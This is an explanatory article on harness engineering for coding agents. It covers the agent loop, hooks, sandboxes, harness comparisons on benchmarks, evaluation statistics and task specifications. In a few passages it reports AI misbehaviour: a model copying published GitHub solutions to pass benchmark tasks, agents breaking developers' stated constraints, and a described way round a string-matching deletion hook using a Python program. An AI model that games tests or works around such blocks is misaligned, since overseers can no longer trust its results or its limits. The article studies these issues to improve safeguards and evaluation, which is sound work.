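# Designing operating environments and specifications for software agents

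## What surrounds a language model when it works as a software agent?

A software agent is a language model that runs in a loop and calls tools to carry out a task, usually a software task such as fixing a bug or upgrading a library. On its own, a language model takes in text, and sometimes images, and returns text. It can't run a program or keep anything in memory from one request to the next (Trivedy, 2026, *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*), so other software, called the harness, has to do these things for it. Two widely used harnesses are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

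The harness sits inside the agent's operating environment, which is made up of the project's code, the machines it runs on, the automatic checks, the access rights and the team's working procedures. Engineers who use agents write less code themselves and spend more of their time on this environment. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the job of engineers on an OpenAI team whose agents produced a million lines of code as designing environments, specifying intent and building feedback loops. Since February 2026, much of this work has been called harness engineering.

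Discussions of software agents constantly use four ordinary programming terms that predate agents. A repository is a project's files and the history of every change to them. A test is a small program that runs part of the code and reports whether the result matches what the programmer expected. A pull request is a developer's request to merge a change into the main version after checks and review. Continuous integration is a service that builds the project and runs its tests automatically on each proposed change.

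### One bug fix, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a page of developer documentation, describes a session that starts with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Before the model receives this request, the harness assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a description of each available tool, any earlier conversation and, finally, the request itself.

The model's first reply is a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. This call names the shell, which runs commands, and gives the command for the project's tests. The harness runs the command and three tests fail. It adds that output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model replies with calls to read auth.ts and the matching test file, and the harness returns their contents. The model's next calls are to edit auth.ts and rerun the tests, and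 all three now pass. The last reply is plain text reporting the fix. Because it contains no tool call, the harness ends the loop and returns control to the person.

OpenAI's Codex works the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a cycle in which each query to the model produces either a tool call or a message for the user, and a message ends the cycle.

So the loop stops when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the bug is fixed. In the example, the loop ended with the bug fixed because the model chose to rerun the tests. It would also have ended if the model had written its closing message straight after the edit. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code therefore advises users to supply a check that the agent can run, since otherwise only the agent decides whether the work is finished. A harness can also stop the loop early by capping the number of tool-use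 rounds or the money spent. A cap of two rounds would have ended this session before the edit. Anthropic's development kit sets neither cap by default.

Because the model keeps nothing between queries, Codex resends the whole history each time. The history can eventually outgrow the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model can handle in one query, including its reply. If each tool call adds *k* tokens, then, leaving aside the opening prompt, the *n*th query contains about *kn* tokens and the session sends about *kn*(*n*+1)/2 in total. After a hundred calls at 1,000 tokens each, the prompt is 100,000 tokens long and Codex has sent about five million. Bolin explains that caching avoids most of the repeated computation. The provider can reuse its earlier work as long as the start of the prompt stays identical, so Codex adds new messages to the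 end where it can instead of changing old ones.

Caching does not free space in the context window, so when the history passes a set length, the harness compacts it by replacing it with a shorter version. Compaction can drop details. According to Anthropic's glossary, instructions that a user gave only in conversation may be lost when Claude Code compacts the history, but the harness rereads the project's main instruction file from disk.

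At the end of such a session, the fix exists only in one working copy. Someone still has to open a pull request, wait for continuous integration, and respond to reviewers. An agent can do much of this through the same loop, since each step is another tool call. Lopopolo describes agents that reproduce a reported bug, fix it, open the pull request, repair any build failures, and merge the change, asking a person only when judgment is needed. Lopopolo warns that this depends heavily on that repository's tooling.

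### Instructions and constraints

People who put agents to work have four overlapping things to design: the environment, the specification, the constraints, and the procedure. The environment is what the agent can reach and what tools it has. A specification is a written statement of what the result must do and how a person or an automated check will judge it. "Fix the failing tests" is a very small specification, and the result is judged by whether those tests pass. A constraint is a limit that the environment enforces regardless of the model's output. A procedure sets the order of work and who does which part. For example, it might require the agent to plan first and a person to approve the plan before any file changes.

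Much of this reaches the model only as instructions, meaning text that the model reads and may or may not follow. Instructions most often come in a context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which tells agents about a repository. The harness loads this file at the start of a session. Anthropic's page on these files states that Claude treats them as context and that they don't enforce anything. The page recommends using a hook to block an action regardless of what the model chooses. A hook is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call.

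In an example from Anthropic's hook documentation, the model requests a shell command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Before running the command, the harness passes it to the hook script, which finds the string and returns a refusal. The harness then blocks the call itself, without relying on the model to comply, and shows the model the reason.

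However, a constraint blocks only the actions it is written to catch. The script in the example looks for one string of characters. After a refusal, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If it tried a short Python program that deleted the same folder, the program would go through because it would not contain that string. Codex's protection is also limited in scope. Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated place with limited access to files and network, and describes those limits in the prompt. The sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Bolin notes that tools the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. A user who assumes the sandbox covers those tools has less protection than they expect.

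Instructions are still worth writing. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, Hashimoto (2026) describes keeping an AGENTS.md file for the terminal program Ghostty in which every line addresses some bad behavior by an agent, and reports that the file almost completely stopped them all. This is one developer's experience with one project, but adding a line of text takes little effort. It seems sensible to use an instruction where a lapse would mean a retry, and a constraint where one lapse could destroy a database.

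A failing test outputs text, which the model can disregard. The test becomes a constraint if the repository is configured to block merging any pull request with a failing test.

### Seven parts of a harness

For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses to find out what they consist of. Four come from companies that make models: Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. The other seven are open-source projects. One of those, OpenClaw, is a messaging assistant that passes coding work to other agents, so strictly only ten are coding harnesses. Most of the versions date from July 2026, but the version of Aider, one of the open-source projects, is from May, and the newest source available for Claude Code was a snapshot from March. The developers of all eleven had to decide how to handle the same seven subsystems, even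 if they decided to leave one out.

| Subsystem | What it does | At the small end | At the large end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates between querying the model and running its tool calls; handles stopping and recovery | Mini-SWE-Agent: a plain loop over one shell tool | OpenHands: a permanent log of every event, with tool calls running in parallel |
| Model integration | Assembles the prompt and talks to the model provider's service | Mini-SWE-Agent: one library call and one text template | Pi: connections to 35 providers |
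| Tools and actions | Defines what the model can do, above all how it edits files | Mini-SWE-Agent: the shell and nothing else | Claude Code: 43 tools, some of which load only on demand |
| Memory and context | Rations the context window and keeps knowledge between sessions | Mini-SWE-Agent: the full history, never shortened | Codex: a memory that the agent maintains across sessions |
| Safety and permissions | Decides what runs, what needs a person's approval and what may never run | Mini-SWE-Agent: limits on cost and number of steps | Codex: policy rules, a model that reviews approval requests, and sandboxes for three operating systems |
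| Orchestration | Starts further agents and coordinates them | Aider: none, by design | Claude Code: agents that can start agents of their own |
| Extensibility | Lets users add tools, scripts and instructions | Mini-SWE-Agent: any Python object with the right methods will fit | Codex: plugins from a marketplace |

Nearly all the entries in the small column come from Mini-SWE-Agent, a research project from Princeton and Stanford. Its core is about 100 lines of Python. The connection to the model, the execution environment and the script that starts it take a bit more, according to the project's own description, *The minimal AI software engineering agent*. Codex has about 1.1 million lines. Yet on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from public repositories, the spring 2026 scores were at least 74% for Mini-SWE-Agent, 77.6% for OpenHands, 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex.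 Each harness ran with different models and settings, so the scores can't be used to rank them, but they show that a loop and a shell are enough for a large share of bug fixes.

Barbaste and colleagues interpret the other million lines as mostly serving purposes that such a benchmark does not measure: safety, recovery from errors, control of costs, and ways for people and other programs to connect. Roughly three-fifths of the code in OpenCode, another of the eleven, belongs to its terminal, web and desktop clients and its programming kit. The safety row of the table matters more to anyone running an agent on their own machine. Mini-SWE-Agent's two built-in limits cap how long it runs and how much it spends, but they don't restrict which files it deletes, so that protection has to come from the container or machine it runs on.

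### The maker's harness and the user's

A team that adopts an agent gets most of these parts ready-made and adds its own. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler (2026) draws this as three rings, with the model in the middle, the product builder's harness around it, and the users' own harness on the outside. The builder supplies the standing instructions, the code search method and perhaps the orchestration. Users add context files, hooks, connections to the team's other systems, and checks such as linters, which flag suspect code without running it. Böckeler sorts these additions by whether they steer the agent before it acts or react afterwards.

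The prompt combines the layers that surround the model. Codex labels each message with one of four roles, in descending order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. The sandbox description and any developer instructions from the settings file go in as developer messages. Project and personal instructions follow as a user message, with the more specific ones later, and the user's request comes last. In Claude Code, an organization can add another layer through managed settings, which neither the user nor the project can override.

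An outer harness is also becoming easier to move between products. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions from April and July 2026 and found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's hook vocabulary word for word and now shipped an importer for Claude Code sessions and settings.

### Where the term came from and what it covers

Programmers used the word "harness" long before they had agents. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) traces it from a draft horse's tack to the test harness, which runs code under controlled conditions, and then to the evaluation harness, which scores a model or an agent on a set of tasks. The older senses are still in use, and this confuses people. The SWE-bench harness grades an agent from outside, while an agent harness is part of the agent.

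By January 2026 Bolin was using the word "harness" for the core of Codex. In a post on February 5, Hashimoto used the phrase "harness engineering" for the habit of engineering a fix whenever an agent makes a mistake, so that it never makes that mistake again. Lopopolo's article, published six days later, had the phrase in its title. Böckeler, in the memo *Harness Engineering* (2026), noticed that the article's text contains the word "harness" only once, and wondered whether the title was an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto. On March 10 Trivedy defined an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything that isn't the model. Kyle (2026), in *Skill Issue*, and Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, both credit Trivedy with coining the term. Barbaste and colleagues credit Hashimoto with the first use and Trivedy with the definition, which fits the dates better.

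Definitions of "harness" differ mainly in how much they include. Trivedy's rule is the broadest. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) limits the term to the part that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. It classes prompts and tool descriptions as "scaffolding", but acknowledges that products use "harness" in the broad sense. Kyle treats harness engineering as a branch of context engineering, the management of what enters the context window, which fits context files well but sandboxes rather poorly. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates the infrastructure that the system provides from code that the agent writes for its own use as it works, such as a temporary tool or a new test. Trivedy's rule would count both as harness, but the distinction is useful because a limit does little to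 constrain an agent that can rewrite it.

The strictest proposal comes from de Macedo, who sets four conditions, each necessary and all together sufficient. While the task is under way, the system must

1. run a loop in which each step depends on what the previous one turned up;
2. give the model tools that can change something outside it;
3. choose what enters and leaves the context according to the content of the task, and not merely by cutting at a certain length;
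4. include at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates.

Inline autocomplete, which suggests the next line of code at the cursor, fails the test because it neither runs a loop nor changes the repository. A pipeline that always runs the same steps in the same order also fails. The fourth condition requires a constraint, not just an instruction, so a cap on tool calls satisfies it, but a log entry or a request in the prompt does not.

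On a strict reading, the third condition excludes Mini-SWE-Agent, which keeps its whole history and selects nothing. De Macedo's own table describes a system of that kind as a naive wrapper, brittle on long tasks. Barbaste and colleagues adopt the core of de Macedo's definition but still count Mini-SWE-Agent among their eleven harnesses. Their usage is more practical, because a program that runs the loop, executes the tool calls and enforces a spending limit does a harness's work, even if poor context management makes it a weak harness for long tasks.

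## How much of an agent's performance comes from its environment?

The most direct way to measure the environment's effect is to run the same model on the same tasks in different harnesses. Published comparisons of this kind range from no measurable difference to a gap of nearly 28 points. A strong model's score usually varies by only a few points across competently built harnesses, though the cost can differ a lot. Weaker models seem to depend more on the harness. Small gaps are hard to interpret because the same agent's score changes from one run to the next.

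### LangChain's 14 points

LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model, GPT-5.2-Codex. The benchmark has 89 command-line tasks in fields from debugging to biology. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how the team used agents to read the records of failed runs and then fixed recurring faults.

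In the most common failure, the agent wrote a solution, reread its code, decided it looked fine and stopped. The team rewrote the system prompt (the harness's standing instructions) to set out a sequence of steps that ended with running tests. It also added middleware, LangChain's term for hooks around model and tool calls. One hook reminds the agent to check its work against the task when it is about to finish. Others list the available directories and tools at the start, warn the agent about time, and suggest a new approach after many edits to one file.

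Part of the gain depends on the benchmark's time limits. At the model's highest reasoning setting, the agent kept running out of time and scored 53.9%, compared with 63.6% one setting lower. Real coding work rarely has such strict limits, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours per task, which frontier models rarely use up. LangChain also tuned and scored the harness on the same 89 tasks, so some of the fixes may help only on those tasks.

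### Agentic Harness Engineering

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of tuning with three agents. One attempts the tasks, one diagnoses the runs and one edits the harness. All three run on GPT-5.4, so a stronger model's help can't explain the gain.

The starting harness has one shell tool and no middleware, skills or sub-agents. Lin and colleagues kept it this small so that every addition would have to be shown to help. The harness is stored as separate files of seven kinds: system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware, skills (reusable instructions for a type of job), sub-agent settings and long-term memory. Each edit is a separate entry in the repository's history, so the system can undo one without changing the rest.

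1. The first agent attempts all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice each.
2. From the second round on, the system compares the results with the predictions attached to the previous edits, and reverts the edits that failed.
3. The diagnosing agent reads the records, writes a report on why each task succeeded or failed, and condenses the reports into an overview.
4. The editing agent reads all this and changes the harness. For each edit it writes down the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.
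5. The system saves the new harness and keeps track of the best-scoring version so far.

The editing agent can write only to the harness's files. The model's settings and the program that grades the tasks are read-only, so the agent can't raise the score by setting the model to reason more or by disabling the grader.

Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex scored 71.9% on the same tasks but was still ahead on the 30 hardest, with 56.7% against 53.3%. The editing agent was much better at predicting benefits than harm. It predicted 51% of the tasks that its edits fixed, compared with 11% for random guessing. It predicted only 11% of the tasks that they broke, compared with 5% for guessing, so rerunning the tasks was essential for catching bad edits.

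The improvement carried over to other models much better than to other tasks. Lin and colleagues tested the finished harness, unchanged, with other models on the same 89 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 10.1 points over the starting harness, Qwen 3.6 Plus 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.1. On those tasks, GPT-5.4 itself gained 2.3 points at each of two other reasoning settings. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks, although the agent used 12% fewer tokens.

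To see where the gain came from, Lin and colleagues added one part at a time to the starting harness.

| Added to the starting harness | Contents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One shell tool | 69.7% |
| Long-term memory | Twelve lessons about specific pitfalls | 75.3% |
| Tools | A 1,364-line shell tool that shows relevant hints from nearby files | 73.0% |
| Middleware | A forced check before the agent finishes | 71.9% |
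| System prompt | 79 lines of general working rules | 67.4% |
| All four | | 77.0% |

Tools, middleware and memory each helped when added alone, but the system prompt did not. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to several parts pushing the agent towards the same final checks, so that it uses up turns repeating them. The memory is also text that the model reads, so the system prompt's result doesn't show that text is ineffective. The results suggest that specific lessons help more than general rules, but this is tentative because the system prompt's loss amounts to two tasks out of 89.

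### Several models in several harnesses

The starting harness, with its single shell tool, was already within about two points of Codex. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in a larger experiment, which ran three open-weight models on 642 repository tasks in the Pi, OpenCode and Mini-SWE-Agent harnesses. Pi and OpenCode have dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing files. Mini-SWE-Agent lacks these tools and also stops any command after 30 seconds.

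| Model | Mini-SWE-Agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six differences between harnesses was statistically significant, and it was 1.7 points. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode. Across all the runs, the choice of task explained 31.7% of the variation in success, the model 2.65% and the harness 0.29%. Most of the rest was unexplained. Each combination of model and harness attempted each task only once, so luck can't be separated from any tendency of a harness to suit particular tasks. Two of the models were also close to the maximum score, which left little room for a harness to improve their results.

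The harness affected token use more than it affected scores. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in Mini-SWE-Agent, with nearly the same score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a far bigger gap in a test of two models on 50 tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Part of that gap probably comes from how tokens were counted, because Goose's totals work out at under 800 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low for an agent that resends its history each turn.

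The model makers' own harnesses don't always have an advantage either. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the length of tasks that agents can complete, based on how long each task takes a skilled person. It found no significant difference between Claude Code and a simple loop for Claude Opus 4.5, or between Codex and METR's own harness for GPT-5. METR notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas its tests have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond.

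Some models perform much worse in one harness than in another. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle requirements of differing priority in a repository, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, another open-source harness. DeepSeek-V3.2 did 10.5 points better in Cline. Even the best model depended on the harness. These results come without significance tests, and because they compare whole harnesses, they can't show which part caused the differences. They still give a team reason to test the exact model and harness it plans to use.

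### What better models take over

Trivedy expects that reminders to run tests and warnings about repeated edits will "dissolve" as models improve. The results above partly support this, because the weaker models gained most from Lin and colleagues' harness and Inkling was the most sensitive to a change of harness. Older models could be more sensitive still. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified when researchers put little effort into drawing out its ability and 62.2% when they put in a lot.

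The argument is convincing for the parts of a harness that make up for something the model does badly, such as planning, finding files, remembering to test or abandoning a failed approach. But better models also make new kinds of harness possible. Harrison Chase, LangChain's chief executive, told VentureBeat that AutoGPT, an early agent, had the same basic design as today's agents and faded because its models couldn't run reliably in a loop. There was little point in improving the harness until models could do that.

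Access limits, by contrast, seem to matter more as models improve, because a more capable model can do more with whatever access it has. When Dan and colleagues were preparing their benchmark, one frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those results held up once the researchers blocked the site. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reran SWE-bench Multilingual with restricted network access and no repository history. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point, while the newer Opus 4.8 Max's score fell by 9.1 points. Cursor's comparison covers only two models.

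Spending caps, credentials and computing resources also have to come from outside the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allowances of processor power and memory. The most generous setting scored 6 points higher than the strictest, nearly as much as Lin and colleagues gained in ten rounds of editing. Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, they let the agent use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large libraries.

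### Telling a real improvement from luck

A team that changes its harness therefore has to keep the machines the same and allow for chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 task runs in total. Scores under identical settings varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In two runs on the same bug, the model produced the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought slightly differently. The agent then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other, and it fixed the bug only in the second. This happened at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine full runs of each agent, and a 1-point gain about 36.

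In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends running each version at least three times and using a paired comparison, in which both versions attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. Both versions tend to pass easy tasks and fail hard ones, so comparing them task by task removes much of the variation due to difficulty. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two versions' scores across *n* tasks, and *c* is the covariance between those scores, the variance of the average difference is (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*c*)/*n*. The more the two versions succeed and fail on the same tasks, the larger *c* is and the smaller this variance.

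For pass-or-fail results, McNemar's test uses only the tasks that one version passed and the other failed. If the change made no difference, each version is equally likely to be the one that passed.

Suppose a team has 140 tasks and runs each one once with the old harness and once with the new. In Dan and colleagues' data, Inkling's results in Mini-SWE-Agent and Pi disagreed on 91 of 642 tasks, or 14%. At that rate, the team would see about 20 disagreements. If the harnesses were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any disagreement, as in a coin toss. Twenty tosses split 14–6 or more lopsidedly about 12% of the time, and 15–5 or more lopsidedly about 4% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the new harness therefore has to win at least 15 of the 20, a net gain of 10 tasks, or 7.1 percentage points.

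Even if the true gain were 7.1 points, the measured gain would often fall short of that mark by chance. For an 80% chance of reaching it, the true split has to be about 16–4, a difference of 12 tasks, or 8.6 points. So 140 tasks, run once, can reliably detect a gain of roughly 9 points. If the team ignored the pairing and compared only overall scores, the smallest gain it could reliably detect would be about 11 points.

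Inkling's scores on those two harnesses differed by 5.8 points. With 642 tasks, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, but a significance test on 140 tasks would detect it only about four times in ten.

Smaller experiments provide even weaker evidence. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness shifted scores on a customer-service benchmark by 27 points, but the experiment used only 15 tasks, so this was a difference of four tasks. Even if the harnesses produced different results on only those four, all four would favor the same harness by chance one time in eight.

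Repeating the runs helps, up to a point. If all the disagreement in the example were luck, four runs per version would halve the uncertainty and lower the detectable gain to about 4.5 points. But running 140 tasks three times is no substitute for running 420 different tasks, because repetition only improves the estimate of how the harness does on those 140. Measuring how it does on other tasks requires adding more tasks.

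The comparison should also include the cost and a cheap alternative. Some elaborate harnesses score higher just because they make more attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, two independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², so a 60% success rate becomes 84%. Real attempts tend to fail on the same tasks, which reduces the gain, but it can still be large. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% within five. Jarmak therefore recommends testing a new harness against a plain call to the model and against one retry. The retry must depend on a signal that would exist in real use, such as a compiler error.

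The agent may also not use the new component, so this is worth checking. Jarmak describes a candidate task that seemed ideal for testing a tool, but the agent worked on it for 41 turns without calling the tool.

### Testing one behavior at a time

An overall score can fall without showing why. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe the narrower tests they use at Google. A behavioral test checks for one observable action. Their code example asks an agent about the weather in Mountain View and fails if the agent's tool calls don't include a web search, even if the answer is right.

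They suggest starting from a recent mistake, such as declaring a task done without running the tests, and writing a check for the missing step. Complex tasks can have several correct routes, so for these they prefer to judge the outcome rather than require a fixed sequence of tools. Because a single run is noisy, they advise against blocking a pull request over one failed run. Instead, they run the tests in batches and track the pass rate over time.

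A behavioral test like this is useful only if the behavior it checks matters, and there is some evidence that running tests does. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly double the odds of solving the task, with the harness, programming language and length of run held constant. This is a correlation, and agents may be more likely to test when a task is going well. Mullen and Gunderman keep full benchmarks alongside their behavioral tests, since an agent can take every expected step and still produce code that doesn't work.

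## How do you specify a task for an agent?

Benchmark tasks come with a detailed description and a grading program, but everyday requests usually have neither. An agent can fulfil a request like "Add pagination to the orders page" in several ways that the person who typed it would reject. A specification rules out most of these before the agent starts.

### What a short request leaves open

A developer who asks for pagination may want numbered pages and get infinite scrolling, which loads more items as the user moves down the page. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report this misreading, among others, in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories and used a language model to find the points where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed cases that the logs did not support, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers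 judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

In 27% of these cases, the agent misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those misreadings the request had left out something important. Across all kinds of problem, an underspecified request was a cause in 15% of cases. The most common problem, found in 38% of cases, was that the agent broke a constraint the developer had stated. Fuller specifications would therefore prevent only some of these failures, and the rules in them would still need checks or enforced limits. The 15% figure is rough because the model that assigned causes agreed with human experts only 72% of the time, and the logs don't show when developers quietly fixed the code themselves.

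Some of the missing information exists only in people's heads. Requirements engineers call this tacit knowledge, meaning things people know but don't think to mention or struggle to put into words. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) argues that models are likely to do badly where such knowledge matters, because nobody wrote it down for them to learn from. For example, the agent can't learn from the code that support staff often send each other links to the orders page.

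*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests which gaps in a task specification do the most harm. It uses 48 tasks, each written in seven versions. One version is complete, and each of the others leaves the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Context includes details such as which of several data sources is authoritative, and constraints are rules about permitted actions and access. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

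| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

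When the goal was missing, most runs failed to finish. Some of those agents had stopped to ask a question, which nobody answered in this experiment. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as before, but every finished run broke a rule. That result is partly a product of the design, because the researchers supplied tools that could reach protected data and then applied rules the agents had never seen. Even so, a missing constraint is harder to notice than a missing goal, because the work looks complete. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state permitted operations and data access first, then the required result, then the inputs.

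### One request written out

Suppose the orders page belongs to a shop's internal website and currently lists all 1,203 orders at once. A specification for the pagination request could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Support staff wait too long for the page to load. They also need to send each other links to the orders they are looking at. |
| Required behavior | Show 50 orders per page, newest first, with numbered links to the other pages. Include the page number in the web address. |
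| Edge cases | If there are no orders, show "No orders yet" and no page links. If the address has a page number that is too high, show the last page. If two orders have the same time, put the higher order number first. |
| Acceptance criteria | With 1,203 test orders there are 25 pages, and the last one lists three orders. Opening the address of page 25 in a new window shows the same three. Going through all the pages shows every order exactly once. With 100,000 test orders, the first page loads within one second on the test server. |
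| Exclusions | No infinite scrolling. Do not change the database structure or add a library. |
| Ask before starting | The export button currently saves whatever the page lists. Should it now save all orders or only the current page? |

An agent that built infinite scrolling would now violate an exclusion, and it would fail the second acceptance criterion because page 25 would have no address to open. The purpose helps with decisions that the other rows don't cover. For example, an agent can infer from it that a link should keep the current search term, since colleagues need to see the same orders.

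Acceptance criteria have to describe something a person or program can observe. "The page should load quickly" would leave the agent to decide what counts as quick. The criterion above gives a time, a number of orders and a machine, so two people who test it should reach the same verdict.

Some evidence suggests that stating the limits of a task helps keep an agent within them. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot experiment by Qu and colleagues with Claude Code and the model GLM-4.6. When the prompt ended with a statement of what was authorized and what was out of scope, the agent never went beyond the request. When the researchers removed only that statement, the agent went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs.

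Fixing a typo doesn't need a six-part document. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) describes five levels of specification for the same change. The first is a one-sentence request, the second adds normal examples, and the third adds counterexamples and exclusions. The fourth uses a decision table or a state machine (a diagram of the states a program can be in and the moves between them), and the fifth uses contracts that a computer can execute. The paper suggests measuring the total effort at each level, including the time spent writing the specification, checking the result and redoing the work. The best level would then depend on the task. This is a proposal for experiments, not a finding, but it fits the interviews by Agarwal and colleagues (discussed below), in which developers said they mostly wrote specifications for large features and skipped them for small fixes.

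### Two stricter ways to write a requirement

Ordinary sentences easily hide a condition or leave it unclear whether something is compulsory. EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, is a set of sentence patterns that Mavin and colleagues published in 2009 to avoid this. "When" introduces an event, "while" a state that must hold, and "if … then" an unwanted situation. After the condition comes the name of the system, the word "shall" and a response. One of the edge cases above becomes:

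> If the requested page number is higher than the number of pages, then the orders page shall show the last page.

The pattern forces the writer to name the trigger and the response, but the response may still be wrong, and the writer may have missed some unwanted situations.

A contract is a more exact specification. Bertrand Meyer's "design by contract" gives a piece of code a precondition, which must be true when other code calls it, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. Suppose a function fetches the orders for page *n*, with 50 to a page. Let *N* be the number of orders and *P* = max(1, ⌈*N*/50⌉) the number of pages, where the brackets mean rounding up.

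- Precondition: *n* is a whole number and 1 ≤ *n* ≤ *P*.
- Postcondition: the function returns the orders in positions 50(*n* − 1) + 1 to min(50*n*, *N*) of the list, sorted newest first, and changes no stored data.

With 1,203 orders, *P* is 25, and page 25 contains the orders in positions 1,201 to 1,203. A request for page 26 breaks the precondition, so the calling code has to handle it before calling the function, as described in the EARS sentence. A programmer can turn the postcondition into a test that checks every page.

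Writing the contract also shows that the table doesn't cover orders that arrive while someone is paging through the list. Positions depend on the list at the moment of the request. If a new order arrives after someone opens page 1, the last order on page 1 moves to page 2, and that person sees it twice. The shop may not mind, but someone should decide whether to allow it.

A precise function contract doesn't specify the whole task. Infinite scrolling could satisfy the same contract by calling the function to fetch page 2 when the user reaches the bottom of page 1. Only the exclusion and the requirement for numbered links rule it out.

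### When the agent should ask

No specification covers everything, so the agent sometimes has to guess or ask. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* defines the value of a question as the expected loss without an answer minus the loss from asking. If the agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong about the export button, and a wrong guess means an hour of rework, the expected loss is 18 minutes, so a question that takes two minutes to answer is worth asking.

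Agents rarely ask for clarification on their own. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents in three harnesses asked in about 9% to 11% of runs with incomplete or ambiguous tasks, and those in the fourth, NullClaw, asked in 27%. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the complete version of the task. By this estimate, the success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but would have reached only 3.2% when constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about rules they had no reason to suspect existed.

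*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarification in software tasks, found that performance often levels off or declines as agents ask more questions, while the burden on the user grows. This is a reason to list the important open questions in the specification, as in the last row of the table, instead of telling the agent to ask whenever it is unsure.

### Spec-driven development

Since 2025, several tools have turned this idea into a fixed sequence of documents, an approach called spec-driven development. The specification comes first, then a plan, then a list of tasks, and only then the code. For the orders page, the specification would contain the table above. The plan might be to select the 50 orders in the database query instead of in the browser. The first task might be to add a page number to that query.

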